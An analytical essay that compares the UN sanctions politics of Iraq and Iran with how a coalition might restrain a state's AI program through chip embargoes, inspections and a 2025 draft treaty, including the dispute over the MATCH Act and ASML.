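According to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026), the committee that is supposed to run the sanctions on Iran held no meetings between September 2025 and June 2026. It received thirteen requests for exemptions from the freeze on Iranian assets, and each time Russia and China wrote that they did not recognise the committee or consider themselves bound by the sanctions. The committee works by consensus, as the 661 Committee did, and it could not appoint experts, update its list of targets or agree on a report.

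On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed a resolution to renew the mandate of the expert panel on the Iran sanctions. The panel had no members because the sanctions committee had never agreed on whom to appoint. Eleven Security Council members voted for the resolution, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). The sanctions remained in force (i24NEWS, 2026, *Russia and China block the extension of sanctions monitoring against Iran*). The committee also continued, since unlike the panel it has no fixed term. The United States said it would stop trying to set up the panel and would instead press for a committee chair and an updated list of targets (Anadolu Agency, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*).

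This opposition goes further than anything Russia or China did over Iraq. In the 1990s they evaded some of the rules and criticised others, but they accepted that the embargo was binding. The 2015 mechanism kept them from blocking the return of the sanctions on Iran, but it could not force them to enforce them or to let the committee work.

China's and Russia's motives are as hard to separate as they were over Iraq. China buys most of the oil that Iran exports. In an editorial published by its broadcaster, VOA, the American government accuses Russia of buying Iranian missiles and of supplying Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026. Both countries therefore have material reasons to resist the sanctions and any panel that would report on them. But Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. China asked Washington in the September debate to rule out further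 strikes, and the United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026. A government opposed to American force would have had reason to act as China did even if it bought no Iranian oil.

France's position on Iran is almost the reverse of its position on Iraq. In 1999 it proposed ending the oil embargo before Iraq had fully accounted for its weapons. In 2025 it helped restore sanctions on Iran because the government would not account for its uranium. This is consistent with the commercial explanation, because American sanctions had driven the oil company Total and other French firms out of Iran in 2018, leaving France little business to lose. A security explanation fits at least as well, because France believed Iran was close to being able to build a nuclear weapon, whereas by the late 1990s the International Atomic Energy Agency saw no sign that Iraq had kept any significant capability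 from its earlier secret weapons programme.

### Speeches by the permanent members since 1992

Individual cases may be unusual, so it helps to look at many sanctions at once. *Russia and China in UN Security Council Debates on Sanctions, 1992–2023* (Peez and Scherzinger 2025) covers 6,044 Council speeches that mention UN sanctions, 2,499 of them by permanent members. Peez and Scherzinger used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to classify each speech as supportive of sanctions, neutral or opposed. They excluded speeches mainly about sanctions that states had imposed without the Council.

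| Period | Russia: supportive | Russia: opposed | China: supportive | China: opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–1999 | 43% | 33% | 29% | 55% |
| 2000–2009 | 52% | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| 2010–2019 | 32% | 47% | 26% | 34% |
| 2020–2023 | 17% | 66% | 29% | 42% |

Britain, France and the United States together opposed sanctions in fewer than 2 per cent of their speeches. France was more often neutral than the other two, especially in the late 1990s and early 2000s, when the Council was arguing about Iraq.

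The model's classifications matched those of human coders on 76 of 100 sampled speeches, so it probably misclassified about one speech in four. Errors on that scale make a difference of a few points meaningless, but they are unlikely to explain a rise in Russian opposition from 20 to 66 per cent. When the researchers reworded the model's instructions, the new results correlated closely with the originals.

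The figures for the 1990s support the sovereignty explanation for China but not for Russia. China opposed sanctions in more than half of its speeches, regardless of the country targeted, though it made exceptions for measures against rebel groups and terrorists. It vetoed Council resolutions on Myanmar in 2007 and Zimbabwe in 2008. Russia supported sanctions more often than it opposed them. Its objections in the late 1990s were mostly about Iraq, where it cited the humanitarian harm, and Yugoslavia, where it wanted the Council to ease the sanctions. It strongly supported sanctions on the Angolan rebel movement UNITA. In 2000 it brokered an arms embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea, two sovereign states, which the Council limited to twelve months. Russia may have genuinely disliked open-ended sanctions, but in the 1990s it did not generally object to the Council punishing governments.

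Peez and Scherzinger argue that heavy American use of unilateral sanctions, imposed without the Council, also helped turn Russia and China against UN sanctions. They infer this from the timing, diplomats' statements and interviews with experts, not from a statistical test, and write only that anger at unilateral sanctions is "potentially bleeding into" views of UN sanctions. Russia turned against UN sanctions between 2011 and 2014, when it also felt betrayed over the Council's resolution on Libya, backed the Syrian government in a civil war and came under Western sanctions for annexing Crimea. Counting speeches cannot show how much each of these mattered.

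One of the paper's results suggests that American unilateral sanctions were not enough by themselves to turn states against UN sanctions. Elected members from outside the West also increasingly object to the American sanctions, yet they opposed UN sanctions in only about 10 per cent of their speeches and supported them in 55 per cent. In any case, the argument concerns a change that began at least eight years after the invasion of Iraq.

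Speeches also don't show how well governments enforce sanctions. Research on sanctions-busting, in which other countries expand their trade with a sanctioned state, is more relevant to enforcement. The political scientist Bryan Early, one of the experts whom Peez and Scherzinger interviewed, has studied this across many cases of American sanctions since 1950. He found that much of the trade followed profit and that American allies often took part. His findings suggest that commercial ties tend to weaken enforcement, even among governments that have no dispute with Washington. Jordan and Turkey, both friendly to the United States, fit this pattern in the case of Iraq.

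### From many cases to one

A statistical link between trade and weak enforcement makes a commercial motive more plausible before anyone examines a particular case. This is a reason not to dismiss the commercial explanation for Russia, which had a large debt and a large oil contract at stake. But a link that holds on average may not hold in every case, and it cannot show that a particular government would have behaved differently without the trade. Russia would fit the pattern even if it had opposed the sanctions entirely because of the bombing.

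The Council's choice of targets also distorts the averages. It seldom sanctions a country where a permanent member has a great deal to lose, because that member can veto the sanctions at the start. Most UN sanctions therefore involve countries where the permanent members have modest interests, such as the African countries in civil war that make up much of the record. Iraq was sanctioned only because it had invaded Kuwait, which made the first vote easy for governments with large claims on Iraq. Averages drawn mostly from less important trading partners may understate how strongly those claims influenced Russia and France once the invasion was over.

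Iraq also influenced the later cases, so they are harder to treat as separate tests. Partly because of the reported harm to Iraqi civilians, governments moved in the early 2000s from general embargoes to travel bans, asset freezes and other measures against particular people. Russia expressed less opposition to sanctions in Council speeches in that decade than in the 1990s. It may have objected less because sanctions did less harm to civilians, or because they no longer kept it from collecting nearly $8 billion in Iraqi debt.

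## What each explanation predicts for a coalition against an AI program

After the Iraq sanctions, governments moved from general embargoes to narrower measures, and a narrow measure seems well suited to AI. Training the most powerful models takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. A coalition could refuse to sell those chips, or the machines that make them, to a state with a forbidden AI program. Whether its members kept refusing would depend partly on the motives that divided the Security Council over Iraq.

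### Ways to restrain an AI program

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that governments could use to stop training runs above a chosen size. Export controls and production caps would limit the supply of chips. A global registry would track who held them, and sellers would have to check their customers' identities. Manufacturers might also build limits into the chips, though that technology needs more work.

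A state that cannot buy chips can rent computing power from a data centre abroad, so a coalition would also have to restrict cloud access. The US Commerce Department has already moved to stop Chinese AI companies from using overseas data centres, according to *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* (Reiners, 2026).

A chip embargo would do little to stop a project that already had enough chips. Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI, can perform about 989 trillion operations a second. Ten thousand H100s running at half that speed would complete 10²⁴ operations, the limit in one draft treaty, in a little over two days. A hundred thousand would finish a run a thousand times larger in under eight months. A coalition that discovered such a project late would therefore have reason to consider general trade sanctions, sabotage or military force.

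### The 2025 draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Scher and his colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and believe that superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at all mental tasks) could kill everyone if anyone builds it before researchers know how to control it. They acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

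Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Nobody could keep more computing power than 16 H100s provide outside a monitored facility. Members could keep using existing AI under supervision, while states outside the treaty would be denied the chips.

The United States and China would at first be the only members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus. The draft sets out what happens when one member suspects another of cheating:

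- The suspected state has five days to explain itself.
- If the Executive Council agrees to a "challenge inspection", the state must open the site within 24 hours.
- If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes.

Any member with "credible evidence" of a project to build superintelligence could take Protective Actions on its own, against members or non-members, without waiting for that recommendation. The draft describes these actions as a last resort, to be taken after sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council except in emergencies. Other members would promise in advance not to retaliate, and the Executive Council would review each action afterwards.

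The consensus rule would give Washington and Beijing a lot of protection, because either could block a challenge inspection of its own data centres or a finding that its own strike was unjustified. The treaty has no end date and only the Executive Council can amend it, so either country alone could also keep the restrictions in force, much as the United States could with its reverse veto over Iraq. The main safeguard against either cheating is that each would also monitor the other using its own intelligence services.

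Scher and colleagues cite UNSCOM and the 1998 bombing of Iraq as a precedent for Protective Actions. They caution that precedents show only that governments can take such actions, not that the actions work. The Iraq precedent is discouraging because the bombing ended the inspections.

Older arms control bodies have had similar trouble with consensus. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a review of five agreements, notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency can report a violation but must leave any punishment to the Security Council and individual states. The Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members coordinate export controls by consensus, has struggled to update its lists, and Russia has been accused of blocking the changes. A government can also stop cooperating over a dispute unrelated to the agreement, as Russia did in 2023 when it suspended New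 START, its nuclear arms treaty with the United States, mainly citing Western support for Ukraine.

### The chip export-control coalition

The states that restrict sales of chips and chipmaking tools to China are the closest existing example of such a coalition. The comparison is imperfect because these states are trying to slow a competitor rather than enforce a treaty that China has signed.

The United States leads this coalition but has enforced its own controls unevenly. Reiners argues that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, almost single-handedly persuaded President Trump and his cabinet to enforce the controls on Nvidia's chips laxly. In November 2026 a scandal broke over Megaspeed, a Singapore company at the centre of allegations of chip smuggling to China. The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist on 23 November (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed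 to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). It also listed six other entities in Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia, citing a significant risk that the listed companies would divert chips to unauthorised users (*US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis*, 2026). Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. A few days earlier, Yang (2026) had described another apparent leak of chips to China in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*.

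The scandal revived the MATCH Act, a bill that had looked unlikely to pass. Senators from both American parties had introduced it in April 2026 to bring allies' export controls into line with American ones. Its main European target is ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the market for lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. ASML already faces limits on selling its advanced machines to China. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML exposes ‘America First’ tech* (Ma, 2026) reports that the bill would extend those limits to the sale and servicing of its older immersion deep ultraviolet machines. China provides about a fifth of ASML's revenue, and *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (IO+, 2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk.

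The Dutch government called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). On 25 November its foreign minister said in Beijing that the Netherlands must make its own decisions on export controls (People's Daily Online, *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction*, 2026). The next day the trade minister told parliament that if the bill became law, the government would ask Washington not to enforce it and would consider countermeasures with the European Union.

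Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) quotes the EU trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, as saying that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed." Chinese state media, including Xinhua, have an interest in publicising a Western split, but they took much of this from reports by Reuters, Bloomberg and POLITICO.

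Coalition cohesion, meaning how far the members keep applying the controls and supporting them in public, was therefore mixed in early December 2026. The Europeans objected to extending the controls, but Sefcovic defended the existing European ones as effective. Chips were leaking through companies in countries outside Europe, and Washington had been slow to stop this.

As with Russia in 2001, money and sovereignty both explain the Dutch position, and the government cites both, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Washington could tell the motives apart by offering to negotiate the same restrictions as equals. The offer should make the Dutch government more willing to agree if its concern is who decides, but if its concern is ASML's sales, it should still refuse unless someone covered the loss.

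The other governments' support is slightly better evidence that sovereignty matters. Germany has a commercial interest, since two of ASML's main suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf, are German, but Portugal has no comparable industry to protect. However, Portugal had very little to lose by making a supportive statement at a meeting.

### A hypothetical case

Suppose that a medium-sized state without a veto in the Security Council has signed a treaty like the 2025 draft. Satellite images and a whistleblower then reveal a data centre with 100,000 unregistered chips, and the state refuses to admit inspectors. Five powers have to respond:

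- the leader, which has the strongest armed forces and most wants to stop the project;
- the toolmaker, whose companies build chipmaking machines;
- the lender, which financed the host's power stations and data centres;
- the neighbour, whose ports and cloud companies serve the host;
- the distant power, which trades little with the host but has separatists of its own and dislikes outside intervention.

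A coalition can embargo chips and chipmaking tools, embargo almost all trade, or combine a general embargo with a threat of force. The predictions in the table are inferences from Iraq and the later disputes, and nobody has been able to test them on a coalition against an AI program.

| Explanation | Who defects first | Trigger | Likely speed | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | The neighbour from a chip embargo; the lender from a general one | The host offers business or access to its models, or threatens to withdraw them | Weeks | Compensation agreed in advance |
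| Humanitarian | A power with a free press and little fear of the project | Reports that a general embargo is harming civilians | Months or years | Exemptions and independent surveys |
| Sovereignty | The distant power | Intrusive inspections, or sanctions without an end date | By the first review | Fixed tests, expiry dates and neutral inspectors |
| Opposition to force | The distant power, or an ally that expected a say in the decision | The leader claims a right to strike alone | Days | A joint decision before any attack |

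#### Money

The toolmaker might lose the most sales under a chip embargo, but its government can easily keep track of a few very large machines. Chips are small and pass through many traders, so the neighbour's enforcement would probably fail first. The neighbour could stop looking closely at its own companies, as Jordan and Turkey did when they bought Iraqi oil outside the UN's control, and it would not have to announce the change.

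A general embargo would hurt the lender more, because the host would have little income to repay its loans. The host could then threaten to favour other creditors, much as Iraq threatened Russian contracts before Russia refused the revised sanctions in 2001. It could also offer early or cheap access to its new models. The toolmaker, which would gain little from a chip embargo, might find that offer more tempting than the lender would.

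If money is the problem, the coalition should cover lost profit, which is much less than lost sales. For ASML, that would be less than the $9 billion in sales at risk. The neighbour might need help with customs inspections as well as money. Scher and colleagues suggest rewarding members with security and access to AI infrastructure. Wasil and colleagues point out that the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies already help their members with peaceful uses of nuclear technology and chemistry.

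Compensation could encourage governments to refuse support until they are paid. Washington may have created this incentive when it released Russian contracts after Russia had refused the revised sanctions. Agreeing on a formula before any dispute would reduce the incentive. The money should also come from the coalition itself. A lender facing a threat of war would have reason to doubt a promise that depended on a new government, as Russia did when Washington offered to honour Russian oil contracts in Iraq.

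#### Civilian harm

An embargo on advanced chips would harm few civilians directly, so the humanitarian explanation predicts little opposition to it. It predicts more opposition to a general embargo, especially one that cut off cloud services that the host's hospitals, banks or water companies relied on. The damage might appear within days, much sooner than malnutrition did in Iraq.

Governments might still react slowly, as France and Russia did after the first reports of hardship in Iraq. Publicity could shorten the delay, and the host would have good reason to publicize any hardship.

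The coalition could exempt food, medicine and essential computing, but the host could use each exemption to hide computing for the project. The coalition could also arrange its own surveys from the beginning, rather than rely on the host's interviewers, as UNICEF did in Iraq. Reliable figures would help it rebut false claims, but they could also show that it was causing real harm, and a government that cared about civilians would then be right to object.

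#### Sovereignty

The distant power might accept a chip embargo that ended when the host shut down its project. It would be more likely to object if inspectors could go anywhere, or if the coalition's leader could keep the sanctions in place after the shutdown. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) expect on-site inspections to raise concerns about sovereignty and privacy. They think a government's willingness to accept inspections will depend partly on how much it fears AI and how much it trusts other states.

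The 2025 draft requires the inspected state's approval for each member of an inspection team and limits challenge inspections on its territory to 20 a year. But the technical body that coordinates inspections must give the United States and China everything it learns, unfiltered. Iraq could only suspect UNSCOM of helping American intelligence, whereas under this draft the inspected state would know in advance that two foreign governments would receive its information, which is more honest but may be no more acceptable.

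The draft is also vague about how sanctions end. It requires a member that takes Protective Actions to state what would make it stop, but has no such requirement for economic sanctions. The sovereignty explanation suggests adding one. For example, the coalition could promise to lift the embargo once inspectors confirm that the chips are in a monitored facility, unless its members vote to continue it.

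#### Use of force

A coalition could split over the use of force before any attack. In March 1998, Security Council members were already arguing about whether one of them could attack Iraq without a further Council decision. The draft treaty would settle that argument in advance by letting each member judge the evidence and act alone. Scher and colleagues argue that a clear threat deters cheating, and that written limits on strikes make abuse less likely.

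Governments might accept this in principle and still object when the leader used it. They would have to trust the leader's evidence, and they would remember the invasion of Iraq. In the hypothetical case, the leader might announce that it could strike after ten days. The distant power would probably denounce this at once, and an ally that had expected to be consulted might do the same. Either might keep enforcing the chip embargo, since a government can oppose a war and still support containment, as France did in early 2003.

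Requiring a joint decision before any strike would keep these governments in the coalition longer, but it would also let each of them block the strike. The coalition could reduce delay by agreeing beforehand on what evidence would justify force and who would assess it. Even then, the coalition's leader might attack alone if it thought the others were wrong.

#### Choosing a measure

Together, the four explanations suggest that a chip embargo would last longest. It gives some companies a reason to cheat, but it harms few civilians and needs fewer intrusive inspections. It is also the measure least likely to stop a host that already has 100,000 chips. A threat of force might work in time, but all four explanations predict trouble if it is combined with a general embargo.

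The remedies can also work against each other. An expiry date would reassure the distant power, but it would let the lender demand something at every renewal. Russia ended the UN panel on North Korea in 2024 by vetoing its renewal. Compensation avoids that problem only if the lender's real concern is money.

### Where Iraq is a poor guide

The hypothetical host has no Security Council veto, but the United States and China, which have the leading AI programs, both do. The Council could not impose sanctions on either, so a coalition would have to act without it, and governments concerned about sovereignty would have a stronger legal objection. The commercial prediction would also become stronger, because so many countries depend on trade with the target. According to Reiners, when China restricted rare earth exports in 2025 in response to American trade measures, it made sure European companies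 suffered too. He thinks Beijing would probably be willing to make an example of the Netherlands if ASML stopped servicing its machines in China.

If the target were the United States or China, the humanitarian prediction would matter less, since few governments would attempt a general embargo on either economy. The prediction about force would still hold, but a threat against a nuclear power would alarm allies even more, and the coalition's leader would be less likely to make one. Under the 2025 draft, the accused country could also block the Executive Council's response, leaving the other to act alone or withdraw.

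A second difference is that an AI program might endanger the states enforcing the embargo. Few people in Paris or Moscow expected Iraqi weapons to kill them. Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, and that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction should be enough to make governments act. A creditor government that believed this would have little reason to worry about its loans to the embargoed state.

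A government with money at stake might not believe that the AI program is dangerous. The evidence about an unfinished system would probably be even harder to interpret than the inspectors' conflicting reports on Iraq, and the government could sincerely prefer the more reassuring view. Even a frightened government might leave enforcement to others, since it would be just as safe if they succeeded. The commercial prediction therefore holds unless nearly everyone is convinced that the danger is close.

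Fear would probably weaken objections based on sovereignty and civilian harm, which may be why France was harder on Iran in 2025 than it had been on Iraq. Fear might also lead more governments to accept a strike, but it would make the coalition's leader less willing to wait for their agreement.

AI also differs from oil because a model can be copied. Iraq rewarded friendly governments' companies with oil, and a barrel sold to a Russian buyer could not also go to a French one. A host with a powerful model could offer it to every coalition member at once, with access limited mainly by the chips needed to run it. Reiners argues that the European Union already benefits from Chinese competition with the American laboratories that keep their models closed.

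If the host gave another government a complete copy of the model, it could not take the copy back, and that government would no longer need to please it. The host would keep more influence by selling access through its own data centres, but an embargo on chips would limit how many customers it could serve. The commercial prediction holds in either case, though the host's influence would not last as long if it gave copies away.

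A chip embargo would also steadily lose its effect, even if every member enforced it perfectly, because ideas for training models with less computation can be copied. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall 27-fold in three years and more than a million-fold over a period as long as the embargo on Iraq. This is why the draft treaty also restricts AI research and provides for interviews with researchers. Those provisions would give governments more reason to object on grounds of sovereignty.

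The contest might also be much shorter than the Iraq embargo, which lasted almost thirteen years, because the hypothetical project could finish its training run in under eight months. In that time the host could still make commercial offers and the leader could still threaten to attack, so the predictions about offers and threats would matter most. Objections to indefinite sanctions might not have time to develop. Most of the humanitarian harm might not either, unless the coalition cut off essential cloud services.

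But stopping one project would not end the coalition's work. Scher and colleagues think governments may have to keep their restrictions on AI for decades, which makes the Iraqi experience relevant again. Their draft treaty provides for a conference of all members every three years, but only the Executive Council could change the treaty. France and Russia were pressing for a fixed timetable on Iraq about three and a half years after the 1991 ceasefire terms. Members of an AI coalition might well make a similar demand at the first or second conference.
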